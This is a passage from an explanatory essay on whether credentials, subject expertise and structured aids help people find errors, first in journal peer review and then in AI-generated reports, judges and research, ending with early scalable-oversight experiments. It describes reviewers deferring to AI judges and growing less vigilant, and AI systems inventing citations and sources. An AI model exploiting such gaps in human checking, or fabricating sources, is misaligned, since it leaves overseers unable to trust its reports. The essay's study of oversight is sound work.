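The table suggests the main objection to this view, which is that converting a claim only moves the need for expert judgment into the specification, meaning the formal statement, the list of tests or the rule about what to fund. Someone still has to know that Fermat's Last Theorem excludes zero, or that a cost model should let benefits fade. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, carries a notice that a kernel has checked the proofs but people still need to verify that the formal statements match the originals.

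Supporters reply that a specification is much shorter than the work and that experts need to check it only once. Their best example is the Riemann hypothesis. Experts could check its one-line statement instead of 17 million lines, and anyone who later proves something from the hypothesis can use the same definition. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* explains that once a result has a formal proof, mathematicians can build on it without trusting the author or the journal. They still have to decide whether the result is interesting.

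Even in mathematics, the specification can be long. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. According to Xena's November post, stating the theorem alone takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them outside Mathlib, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. A wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable, as with the version of Fermat that allowed zeros, though the inequality about *n* to the power 3/2 shows that this safeguard can fail.

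Outside mathematics, a short specification usually leaves things out. The written outline in NICE's test presumably left some assumptions open, which would explain why the AI tool's model used different assumptions from the original. A specification that settled every assumption would be nearly as long as the model, and a health economist would have to write it.

Specialists can check a model's structure once only if several analyses reuse it. A health service that assesses ten drugs for chronic lung disease could have its economists agree on one model structure and one set of tests for all ten. They would still have to consider how long each drug's benefit lasts. They should also write the tests themselves or review them closely, because an AI system could build the same error about the disease into both the model and its tests, and the model would pass.

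## Do credentials and experience predict who finds errors?

Even a report designed for easy checking leaves some claims for a human expert to check, and whoever picks that expert rarely knows how many errors each candidate would catch. Scientific journals have had this problem for decades. Alam and Patel (2015), in *Peer review*, explain that *BMC Medicine* chooses reviewers for their reputation and their expertise in the relevant subject and methods. They say the belief that such people review well is widespread but untested. By then, however, other journals had tested parts of it, with mostly discouraging results.

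### Ratings of 2,856 reviews

Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, looked for training and experience that predicted good reviews at *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. The journal's editors had long scored every review from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding), with 3 as satisfactory. The study covered 2,856 reviews of 1,484 manuscripts, written by 306 reviewers over four years and scored by 32 editors. The reviewers also answered a survey about their careers. On average, they had finished their specialist training almost 16 years earlier, and 61 percent were associate or full professors. More than half had formal training in judging study quality, and 31 percent had a degree in epidemiology or statistics.

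Callaham and Tercier compared acceptable reviews (rated 3 to 5) with unacceptable ones, and excellent reviews (4 or 5) with satisfactory ones (3). Academic rank, training in judging studies and having led a grant-funded project did not reliably predict the result of either comparison. Reviewers at university-run hospitals did better on both. Experience assessing grant applications was associated with acceptable reviews, and serving on an editorial board was associated with excellent ones. Members of the boards that approve research on human subjects wrote slightly worse reviews than other reviewers. Reviewers less than ten years out of training did better than more senior reviewers, at least before the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

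Even the characteristics that made a difference were almost useless for choosing a reviewer. Callaham and Tercier measured their usefulness by the area under the curve. This is the share of randomly chosen pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable review, in which a statistical model correctly identifies which is which from the two reviewers' careers. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model scored 0.52 for telling acceptable reviews from unacceptable ones, and 0.53 for telling excellent reviews from satisfactory ones.

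The odds of an acceptable review were 1.85 times as high for reviewers from university hospitals as for reviewers from elsewhere. If 9 percent of the reviews from elsewhere were unacceptable, about 5 percent of those from university hospitals would be. An editor who used only reviewers from university hospitals would then lose a lot of good reviewers to avoid a few bad reviews.

Callaham and Tercier found only four earlier studies of the question, and none showed that senior rank helped. At the *Journal of Clinical Investigation*, Stossel (1985) found that reviewers with high rank and a reputation as leaders gave the worst results and turned down the most requests. At a radiology journal, Kliewer and colleagues (2005) found that scores fell with reviewers' age, most steeply at around 60. Black and colleagues (1998) found that *BMJ* reviewers did better if they were under 40 or had training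 in epidemiology or statistics, but these traits explained only 2 percent of the variation in quality.

Evans and colleagues (1993) studied 201 reviewers in internal medicine. A reviewer had an 87 percent chance of producing a good review if they were under 40, came from a top institution, were personally known to the editor, and did not know who had written the paper. A reviewer with none of these characteristics had a 7 percent chance. However, only 4 percent of reviewers had all four, and the researchers used a new, unvalidated rating scale.

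In an editorial, the PLoS Medicine editors (2007), who published Callaham and Tercier's study, called its conclusions "somewhat alarming" and noted that training in epidemiology or statistics had predicted good reviews in Black's study but not in this one. An overall score may not show the benefit of such training. A reviewer with a statistics degree might catch many more statistical errors and still get an ordinary score, because the editor also rates everything else in the review.

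The scores have a more basic weakness as evidence about error detection. Callaham and Tercier did not count the errors that reviewers found. An editor who hasn't noticed an error can't mark a reviewer down for missing it, so a polite, thorough and well-organized review might earn a 5 even if it overlooked a mistake that invalidates the paper.

The study also can't show that a heart specialist and a lawyer would review a heart trial equally well, because the editors considered expertise when they assigned manuscripts, so the reviewers usually had some relevant knowledge. The journal stopped using people who regularly scored 1 or 2, and only 7 percent of the reviews in the study were unsatisfactory. Height has a lot to do with who becomes a professional basketball player, but it is a poor guide to which professional will score most. Credentials could work the same way, screening out people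 who would do very badly without helping anyone choose among the rest.

### Nine planted errors in each paper

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, planted nine major and five minor methodological errors in each of three papers reporting randomized trials, and sent the papers to 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Those who responded found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 percent of them. According to Houghton (2022), in *Keep calm and carry on*, the reviewers found only about one of the five minor errors.

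Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues (2016) report in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* that the reviewers spent nearly two hours on a paper on average, so they don't seem to have rushed. Although they were medical reviewers reading medical trials, their detection rate was about 30 percent, the rate assumed earlier for a lung physician checking a cost model.

Reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a way of assigning patients to treatments that can make the groups differ from the start. They were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. A careful reader can find flawed randomization in the methods section, but may need to know the surrounding research to see a problem with context. Reviewers can also miss an error when the manuscript contains all the evidence they need to find it. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among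 Peer Reviewers* cites a test with a fictitious manuscript in which 68 percent of reviewers did not realize that the results failed to support the conclusions.

Some *BMJ* reviewers probably saw more errors than they listed. One later wrote in *Times Higher Education* about naming three fatal flaws and offering to look for more, but the editors never asked for them. That is a sensible way to review a hopeless paper, and *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* (Del Mar and Hoffmann, 2015) tells reviewers to stop once they find a fatal flaw.

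But stopping early can't be the whole explanation. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had no fatal flaw to stop at, yet they found fewer errors than reviewers who recommended it. Over 60 percent of those who rejected a paper had spotted the biased randomization, compared with less than 40 percent of the others. An organization that relies on an approval should therefore expect the reviewer to have caught fewer errors than the average detection rate for all reviewers suggests.

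Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned the reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught training package or no training. Cochrane's 2023 review, *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, reports that the trained reviewers found 3.25 of nine errors on average and the untrained reviewers found 2.7, and rates the certainty of this evidence as low. According to a summary by ASAPbio, which promotes openness in biology publishing, evidence of a benefit had disappeared six months after the training.

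Training also made reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. Because all three papers in the trial were unsound, rejection was the right recommendation, but the trial can't show whether training improved reviewers' judgment or only made them more suspicious. In a survey cited in *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review*, though, 68 percent of reviewers thought training would help.

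The researchers gave every reviewer the same three papers rather than matching reviewers to papers by topic. Houghton notes that some reviewers may have been unfamiliar with randomized trials. Specialists in each paper's subject might have done better.

### Adding a statistician

The results are more encouraging when a journal picks a reviewer for one kind of claim. Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues (2007), in *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles*, ran a randomized trial at *Medicina Clínica*, a Spanish medical weekly that normally sends each manuscript to two clinical reviewers. The journal added a statistical reviewer for some manuscripts, gave the clinical reviewers a checklist of what a good paper should report for others, did both for a third group, and did neither for a fourth.

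Two evaluators scored 115 of the manuscripts before review and after revision, without knowing which group each was in. They gave 1 to 5 points on each of 36 items, for a maximum of 180. Manuscripts without a statistical reviewer gained between 4 and 5 points. Those with one gained 9.1 points, or 11.3 if the clinical reviewers also had the checklist. Cobo and colleagues estimated that a statistical reviewer added 5.5 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.3 to 6.7. The checklist added only 0.9 points, which could have been due to chance.

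Manuscripts with a statistical reviewer also had one more reviewer than the others, so some of the gain may have come from having an extra reviewer rather than from statistical expertise. Quantitative methods, clear reporting and study design improved most, roughly as one would expect from a statistician's review. However, organization and style improved too, and any careful reader could have helped with those.

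Only 16 of the journal's 39 statistical reviewers had a degree in statistics. Thirteen had trained as physicians, and others as biologists, psychologists, mathematicians or engineers. The journal evidently accepted people who knew the methods, whatever their degree. A rule that only graduate statisticians may check statistics would have excluded more than half of the reviewers behind this result.

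Bruce and colleagues combined the trial with an earlier one and estimated that a statistical reviewer improves the final manuscript by 0.58 standard deviations. If quality follows a bell curve, the average manuscript with a statistical reviewer would be better than about 72 percent of those without one. The estimate is uncertain (the confidence interval runs from 0.19 to 0.98) because it rests on 105 manuscripts, all from *Medicina Clínica* and studied by the same team.

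Bruce and colleagues explain that the quality scale rates whether authors describe their research clearly enough for readers to judge it, not whether the research is any good. A manuscript improves only if the reviewer notices a problem and the authors act on the advice. Cobo also led a later trial that added a review based on reporting guidelines, and authors followed the conventional reviewers' suggestions more closely than those from the added review.

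### Novices with a list of questions

At *Medicina Clínica*, nobody checked whether the clinical reviewers used the checklist they were given. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) tested an online tool that required an answer to every question. They recruited 119 early-career researchers, nearly all physicians, who had never reviewed a randomized trial. After a training module, each used the tool to assess one manuscript. Eight of its nine topics came from CONSORT, the standard guideline for reporting trials, and concerned whether the authors had reported essential information, such as how they randomized patients. For the ninth, the novices compared the manuscript with the trial's public registration to see whether the authors had switched the main outcome.

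The researchers compared the novices with the reviewers who had originally assessed the same manuscripts for 24 journals, about 2.5 reviewers per manuscript. Pairs of experts in systematic reviews supplied the answer key. On average, the novices classified 6.39 of the nine topics correctly, and the original reviewers classified 5.03 correctly. The table counts a topic as an error if the manuscript's authors reported it inadequately.

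| Topic | Novices: detection rate | Novices: false-alarm rate | Usual review: detection rate | Usual review: false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of the trial | 89% | 5% | 11% | 12% |
| Method of randomization | 76% | 15% | 34% | 23% |
| Switched main outcome | 61% | 23% | 11% | 2% |
| Numbers of patients at each stage | 92% | 79% | 18% | 21% |
| Harms | 97% | 92% | 10% | 25% |
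| All nine topics | 84% | 37% | 19% | 20% |

Across all nine topics, the usual reviewers raised concerns about adequate reporting as often as about inadequate reporting, so their sign-off carried no information, as in the case described earlier. The authors had reported 39 percent of the topics inadequately. The figure was 40 percent among the topics the usual reviewers did not criticize and 14 percent among those the novices passed.

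Chauvin and colleagues do not conclude that novices know more than established reviewers. The novices had one narrow task, a tool and some practice, while the usual reviewers had many other things to judge and no instruction to look for these omissions. In the earlier formula *d* = *e* × *k*, the tool probably worked mainly by raising *e*, the chance that a reviewer does the check at all. An optional check seems to have much less effect. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to use reporting checklists probably make little or no difference to how complete papers are.

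The novices did best on items they could look up, such as whether a trial had a registration number. All of them answered the practice questions on registration correctly. They did badly on harms, where they flagged nearly every manuscript, complete or not. Part of the reason may be that the tool rated a topic inadequate if a single detail was missing. The experts did so only when the gap would be a real barrier to using the trial in a systematic review, a judgment that takes experience the tool didn't supply.

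### Why years of reviewing may teach so little

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting flawed judgments, and Klein had studied people who made impressively good quick decisions, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment must contain signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and people must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

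Nurses in neonatal intensive care see reliable early signs of illness and soon learn whether their judgments were right. Some could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, although they couldn't at first explain how. Experts who make long-term political forecasts have less to learn from, because large historical events have few reliable early signs and the outcome arrives years later. In one long study, these experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers.

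Peer reviewers get plenty of practice but rarely find out what they missed. If an error gets into print, years may pass before anybody notices, and even then nobody is likely to tell the reviewer. So someone could review for twenty years without getting better at finding errors, which would explain why seniority predicted so little.

Callaham and Tercier speculate that younger reviewers did better because they are more motivated and spend more time on each review, but in Black's study the time reviewers reported spending did not predict review quality.

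Bruce and colleagues summarize trials in which *Annals of Emergency Medicine* gave reviewers the editor's rating of their work as feedback. Their later reviews did not improve. This result doesn't necessarily contradict Kahneman and Klein's explanation, because a rating of 3 out of 5 doesn't tell a reviewer which error they missed. A statistician who suspects a mistake in a calculation can often redo it and find out the same day whether they were right. That may be one reason why adding statistical reviewers helped when general experience did not, though neither Cobo's trials nor Kahneman and Klein's paper tested this.

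The theory concerns quick, intuitive judgments, and adding up a column of figures doesn't require intuition. But nobody can recompute everything in a long report, so reviewers depend on intuition to decide what looks suspicious. Callaham and Tercier likewise suspect that good reviewers may recognize complex patterns in a manuscript that they couldn't easily teach to others.

Kahneman and Klein also expect most professionals to be skilled at some parts of their job and not others, which they call fractionated expertise. Auditors, for example, may be good at assessing unpaid customer bills and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The lung physician reviewing the drug report has seen many patients return after a few weeks on a new treatment, and has learned what a change in breathlessness means. But the physician has had few chances to compare a twenty-year forecast of a drug's benefit with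 what happened, and may still feel as confident judging the forecast as judging a change in breathlessness.

Del Mar and Hoffmann advise reviewers who are unsure about a statistical analysis to ask the editor for a statistical review. This is good advice but, like the General Medical Council's rule on competence, it protects only against the gaps that reviewers notice. Kahneman and Klein warn that people without real skill in a task don't know when they don't know, and that observers also struggle to see where a professional's expertise ends.

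### From journals to AI-generated work

An organization choosing someone to check an AI-generated analysis has the same information as a journal editor, such as job titles, degrees and years of experience. There is no obvious reason for these to predict error detection better in AI-generated work than in research papers. The *BMJ* result also suggests that a qualified person who reads a whole document without specific instructions may miss most of the errors. The experts in *EduPanel* did only somewhat better, catching 44 percent of the errors planted in an AI system's assessments.

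The exact rates are unlikely to carry over to AI-generated analyses. Schroter and colleagues planted flaws in the design and reporting of trials, the kind medical researchers learn about in methods courses. AI systems make some of these mistakes too, but they also invent sources, as in the Deloitte report. Reviewers could catch far more than 30 percent of invented sources if their organization requires them to look sources up, and far fewer if it doesn't.

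Errors may also be harder to notice in fluent text. When people write research papers, the quality of the writing partly indicates the quality of the work. At *Medicina Clínica*, the manuscripts that editors rejected after review had initially scored 15 points lower on the reporting scale than those they accepted. Experienced reviewers may have learned, without realizing it, to read more carefully when a paper is vague or badly organized. An AI system can write a polished report around a false claim as easily as around a true one, so this cue is far less reliable, and reviewers who still depend on it will read some false claims too casually.

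Consistency can mislead reviewers in a similar way. Kahneman and Klein point out that people's confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than how good it is. The drug report could give the 18 percent fall in hospital admissions in its summary, use it in the cost model and repeat it in the conclusion. The three passages would agree because they all come from the same trial, but a reader might feel three times as sure of the figure.

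Journal reviewers also expect to find problems. *Medicina Clínica* rejected 60 percent of submissions before peer review, and the rest still needed work. Someone checking the output of a reliable AI system may go weeks without finding a serious error, which makes it more tempting to defer to the system. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when algorithms are in charge.

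An organization can give its reviewers the feedback that journals don't by planting errors in some AI-generated reports and then showing reviewers what they missed. Whether reviewers would improve depends partly on how regular the errors are. A statistician can use what they know about bad randomization for an entire career, but developers replace AI models every few months, so a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may have to start again with the next.

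## Does closer subject knowledge improve the checking of AI work?

None of the peer-review trials compared specialists in a paper's topic with outsiders reading the same paper, so they don't show how much a reviewer's exact specialty matters. GPQA, a test that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023, did compare the two groups, but on exam questions. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. Specialists wrote them to be "Google-proof", so that a web search would not reveal the answer.

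According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were working toward a PhD in the relevant field answered 65 percent of questions correctly, or 74 percent excluding questions they later identified as flawed. PhD-level people from other fields got 34 percent right, only nine points better than guessing, despite having unrestricted web access and spending more than half an hour on each question on average.

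AI models have since overtaken both groups. When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39 percent on its "Diamond" subset, the 198 questions that both expert checkers had answered correctly and most outsiders had not. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* listed GPT-6 Astra at 96.3 percent. Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* ranking and no longer adds new models because the top scores cluster around 95 percent. Artificial Analysis prints human scores of 65 and 34 percent beside the models' scores, but the human scores come from the full set. The expert checkers answered every Diamond question correctly, since that was a requirement for including a question in the subset.

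GPQA measured how well people answer questions rather than how well they check answers, but its scores allow a rough estimate for reviewers who check by working out their own answer and comparing. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 such questions and gets 960 right. A specialist who is right 65 percent of the time would disagree with about 336 of the right answers (35 percent) and 35 of the 40 wrong ones (88 percent). An outsider who is right 34 percent of the time would disagree with about 634 of the right answers (66 percent) and 31 of the wrong ones (78 percent). The specialist would catch only a few more errors but raise about half as many false alarms. These estimates assume that people's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and spread evenly over the wrong options.

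Even so, when the specialist and the AI disagreed, the AI would be right about nine times out of ten. A specialist who knew this would be tempted to defer to the AI every time, and would then catch none of its errors. Checking the AI's reasoning for a faulty step is probably a better method than solving the problem from scratch, but GPQA didn't test it.

### Near-experts, deep experts and an AI judge

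*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real review because the same small pool of people read AI-written research reports both as near-experts and as deep experts. Hwang and colleagues were mainly interested in an AI judge, a language model that scores other AI systems' reports on computer science questions. It measures how much of the expected content a report covers, whether its paragraphs are relevant, whether each citation supports its claim, and whether each claim is fully supported.

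Hwang and colleagues hired five people through the freelance platform Upwork, four with PhDs and one with a master's degree. Four of the five served as near-experts, each picking five questions within or close to their own expertise from an existing set. All five served as deep experts, each writing five new questions on a topic they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. For every question, the reviewer scored three AI reports on the AI judge's four measures, which took about 90 minutes. The researchers then compared the reports two at a time and counted how often the reviewer and the AI judge ranked the same one higher or both called a tie.

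| Measure | Near-experts' agreement with the AI judge (20 questions) | Deep experts' agreement with the AI judge (25 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all four | 66.7% | 58.7% |
| Coverage of expected content | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance of paragraphs | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Citations that support their claim | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Claims with full support | 63.3% | 53.3% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude from the first row that the AI judge resembles a near-expert and can't yet reproduce a deep expert's assessment. The results in the other rows are mixed. On relevance, deep experts agreed with the judge more than near-experts did, by 11 points, and on two measures the groups hardly differed.

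In a follow-up, reviewers revisited 151 cases where they had disagreed with the AI judge about relevance. They saw the judge's reasoning where it had given any, and could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference a matter of opinion. Near-experts and deep experts kept their own answer about equally often, 15 to 17 percent of the time. But near-experts switched to the judge's answer significantly more often, while deep experts tended to call the difference a matter of opinion. Some of that switching may be deference, and some may be learning, since a near-expert can read a good explanation and correctly change their mind. Telling the two apart would require knowing when the judge was right.

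The agreement rates have the same problem. If an AI judge picks the better report 70 percent of the time, a reviewer who is always right will agree with it only 70 percent of the time, while a reviewer who copies it will always agree but be right only 70 percent of the time. The deep experts' lower agreement could therefore mean that they saw faults the judge missed, or that they made more mistakes. Hwang and colleagues had no answer key, and it would be hard to write one. When two of their reviewers ranked the same reports by overall preference, they agreed on only 55 percent of the pairs.

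The gap, 40 agreements in 60 pairs against 44 in 75, is also small for the amount of data. If the pairs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. The real uncertainty is larger because the pairs aren't independent. Three pairs come from each question, and only five people did all the scoring.

The questions could also have lowered agreement, even if the reviewers had judged no differently. Someone who writes a question knows what a good answer must contain, including things the wording leaves out. That helps the reviewer, but the AI judge had only the wording, and a question from deep inside someone's research may have been harder for it. Falcon also replaced Elicit as one of the report-writing systems between the two settings. Reviewers had disagreed with the judge especially often about Elicit's reports, so that change should, if anything,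 have raised the deep experts' agreement.

The study supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that a handful of people deferred to an AI more readily when the topic was further from their expertise, at least on questions of relevance. A better test would give near-experts the same questions and reports as the deep experts, with planted errors for both groups to find.

Reviewers who defer to an AI judge may accept claims that are not fully supported when the judge is more lenient than they are. In a separate exercise, 15 AI researchers checked 80 claims from the reports against their citations and agreed with the AI judge on 69 percent. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the judge had rated the claim fully supported and the researcher had not.

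### Authors grading an AI's attempt at their own question

A person who has spent months answering a question knows even more about it than one who has just written it down. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this in what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

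An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 was given each question, along with six days, $3,000 worth of model use, computing hardware and full web access, and had to write its own paper. It couldn't look up the answer, because nobody had published one. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would conference submissions, and rejected both. On a scale of 1 to 6, they gave the personas attempt a 2 and the data attempt a 1, and they rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5, respectively.

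An ordinary conference reviewer has a few hours to review a paper and may work on a different topic. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. The graders in this study had already explored the problem themselves, and the agent's early hypotheses were close to their own first ideas, so they could compare what the agent did next with what a researcher might have done. Viet Nguyen, who graded the data attempt, saw that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work and concluded that no such signal would. Nguyen called this "a huge leap" and named two earlier papers whose work the attempt largely repeated. David Africa, who graded the personas attempt, thought the methodological choices were "bizarre" and the traits under study were hand-picked. In a progress report, Africa had already noticed that the agent's hypotheses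 became narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one.

It is less clear that the graders needed such close knowledge to reject the papers. The agent could send its drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and this reviewer raised many of the same faults. It too objected to the hand-picked traits, and it pointed out that failing with six statistics doesn't prove that no statistic would work. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, it never recommended acceptance. The graders differed from it mostly in which faults they thought mattered. They treated the choice of data as a fundamental flaw, while the AI reviews listed it among many small complaints, and they firmly rejected papers that the AI reviewer usually rated "Weak Reject". Their months of work may have taught them to weigh the faults this way. But both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would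 have rejected them before review. A well-written paper with a wrong conclusion would have been a much harder test of the graders' expertise.

The graders also had reasons to be harsh. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own answers to the same questions. They are co-authors of the study too, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Still, both graders praised the agents' literature reviews and found a few minor results interesting. Kirgis and colleagues have released the graders' reviews so others can judge them.

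Nobody asked ordinary NeurIPS reviewers to assess the same two papers without knowing who wrote them, so we can't tell how much the graders' special knowledge added. Such a comparison would need many reviewers per paper, because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions in 2014 and 2021, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions to accept or reject.

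### Knowing what a field treats as normal

In Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the AI reviewers' most common failing was also a lack of a sense of proportion. Kim and colleagues collected the official human reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, and had three AI models review the same manuscripts. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms from these reviews. Each scientist worked on papers from their own subfield and judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and backed by enough evidence.

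In this study, people wrote the papers and AI did some of the reviewing, so it can't show how well people check AI work. It does show what goes wrong when a reviewer has read a great deal but lacks the tacit knowledge that comes from working in the field.

Sixty percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards, compared with 48 percent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper and 36 percent for the lowest-rated. The AI models could make at most five criticisms per paper. Kim and colleagues regard this as a stricter bar, but it may have helped the models by making them leave out minor points. However, the scientists judged between 82 and 86 percent of the AI models' criticisms to be correct, compared with 92 percent of the best-rated humans'.

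The scientists also wrote comments, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 of them by the weakness they described in the AI reviewers. The largest group, with 54 comments, was about missing the norms of a field. For example, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle-physics paper for giving too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The physicist rating this criticism agreed that the details were missing, but explained that CERN keeps them internal and that authors aren't normally expected to share them. In many other fields the criticism would have been reasonable. Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or beyond the paper's scope.

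A well-trained outsider could make the same kind of mistake with the drug report, whose cost model would probably count a year of healthy life twenty years from now as worth less than a year today. The outsider might flag this as an error, but a health economist would know that such models routinely do it. Together with the GPQA arithmetic, this suggests that close subject knowledge may do at least as much to prevent false alarms as to catch errors. Preventing false alarms is useful because somebody has to investigate every alarm, and people soon stop listening to a reviewer who raises too many.

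However, specialists can be too quick to dismiss an outsider's complaint. A physicist is right that CERN doesn't publish its internal settings, but outsiders still can't easily reproduce the analysis. The scientists rating the criticisms shared the authors' norms, so if a field has a bad habit, this method would count an AI's criticism of that habit as a weakness of the AI. When two of these scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86 percent of the time on whether it was correct, but only 60 percent of the time on which of three levels of significance it deserved.

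A non-specialist could have spotted some of the AI reviewers' mistakes. In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that the AI had called something missing when it was in the paper. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution in China had ignored a known bias in climate models, and a scientist replied with the line numbers of the correction, which anyone reading the methods section carefully could have found.

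The AI reviewers also checked things that specialists tend to skip. Scientists praised them in 28 comments for opening the authors' code, and one admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes so long. Another 27 comments credited them with technical depth in the specialty. A single expert is also far from a complete check, since only about a quarter of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in a second human's review of the same paper.

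### Experts who could have found the error

In the earlier formula *d* = *e* × *k*, closer subject knowledge raises *k*, the chance that a check reveals the error, but not *e*, the chance that the reviewer does the check.

The 12 experts in *EduPanel* had university degrees and teaching experience, but the researchers had not matched them to the topics of the videos. They caught 44 percent of the planted errors, each of which was a false AI score at least two points off on a five-point scale. Although they had already watched and scored every video on their own, they caught only 29 percent of the false scores that were two points off and 55 percent of those that were four points off. More knowledge of physics or biology would probably not have raised these rates much, because the researchers kept only planted errors that a viewer could verify from the video itself.

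The experts could revise their ratings after seeing the AI's scores, but they seldom did. They changed 21 percent of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17 percent where it was right. Keeping a rating is a good response to a planted error, and only about one in six of the revisions in those cases moved toward the false score. But the experts also kept most of their ratings when the AI was right and could have corrected them.

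Catching one real mistake in the videos did require subject knowledge. A lesson on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, placed DNA copying in the first stage, although it happens before meiosis begins. The AI flagged this, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they didn't know enough to judge. A biology teacher might well have caught it. The problem here was *k*, and "expert" was too broad a label for these reviewers.

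The reviewers in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) probably had about as high a *k* as reviewers can have, because they judged AI answers about their own papers. They were ten scientists and engineers from NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each picked three papers and wrote 12 questions about them. An AI system answered using the text of the papers, and the reviewers commented aloud as they read the answers in a two-hour session.

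Their knowledge helped them find errors. All ten noticed places where the AI had misunderstood a paper, and eight found that an answer missed a paper's main point. One had asked what a diffractive optic is. The answer sounded competent but said the device works partly by reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion, and the scientist objected that it relies on diffraction, as its name suggests. Another had asked about the benefits of a safety system in "nominal operation". The system engages only in a crash, and the AI failed to recognize that a crash isn't nominal operation.

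In an earlier phase of the project, two scientists and a specialist in language software read the same 68 AI answers about the scientists' own papers. They came up with 49 labels for what they saw. Both sides used 20 of the labels, the scientists alone used 15, and the software specialist alone used 14. For example, when asked how a team had tested an array of microphones, the AI gave an accurate but incomplete answer. The software specialist noticed that important information was missing, and the scientist identified it as the main test, from which the team had learned most of its lessons. The software specialist paid more attention to how well the AI extracted information from the text. The label counts suggest that even authors reading about their own work benefit from a second reader with different training, although they don't measure the number of errors each reader found.

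Yet when the answers came with full citations, only one of the ten scientists in the later sessions set out to check the citations. The others noticed errors by accident, if at all, including one who saw a mistake in their own name. Anyone who looked could have found the mistakes, as with Deloitte's invented references, and here the citations were to the scientists' own papers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suspect that the scientists didn't know how often AI systems invent citations, and that verifying the details was too tedious for a short session. The AI system ran on Mixtral, a small and now old model, and a better one would make fewer such mistakes.

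After the scientists had commented freely, the researchers gave them a list of 34 questions about possible errors, including whether the AI had made up any part of a citation. Many more of them then reported faulty citations (eight in the study's table, although its text names only five). Their knowledge of the subject had not changed, but they were seeing the answers a second time, which may explain some of the improvement. They also found the list tiring to work through.

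## Can structured help make up for missing expertise?

The NASA scientists already had the knowledge to find the errors, and the list of questions prompted them to use it. A hospital manager reviewing a cost model doesn't have the knowledge to find its errors. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether a chatbot, a critic or a debate can make up for this lack.

### Early results with a chatbot and with debates

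*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test of sandwiching, the design that scores less knowledgeable people against an expert answer key. The researchers hired two groups of five people. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, a collection that runs from high-school to professional level. The other answered questions about 5,000-word stories, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting freely with an AI model and another 100 without it.

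| | Exam questions | Questions about stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| AI alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the AI | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the chatbot did better than both people alone and the chatbot alone. They had worked out sensible tactics, such as asking about each option as a separate true-or-false question and restarting the conversation between questions. In the story task, they asked the chatbot for a quotation and then searched the text for it.

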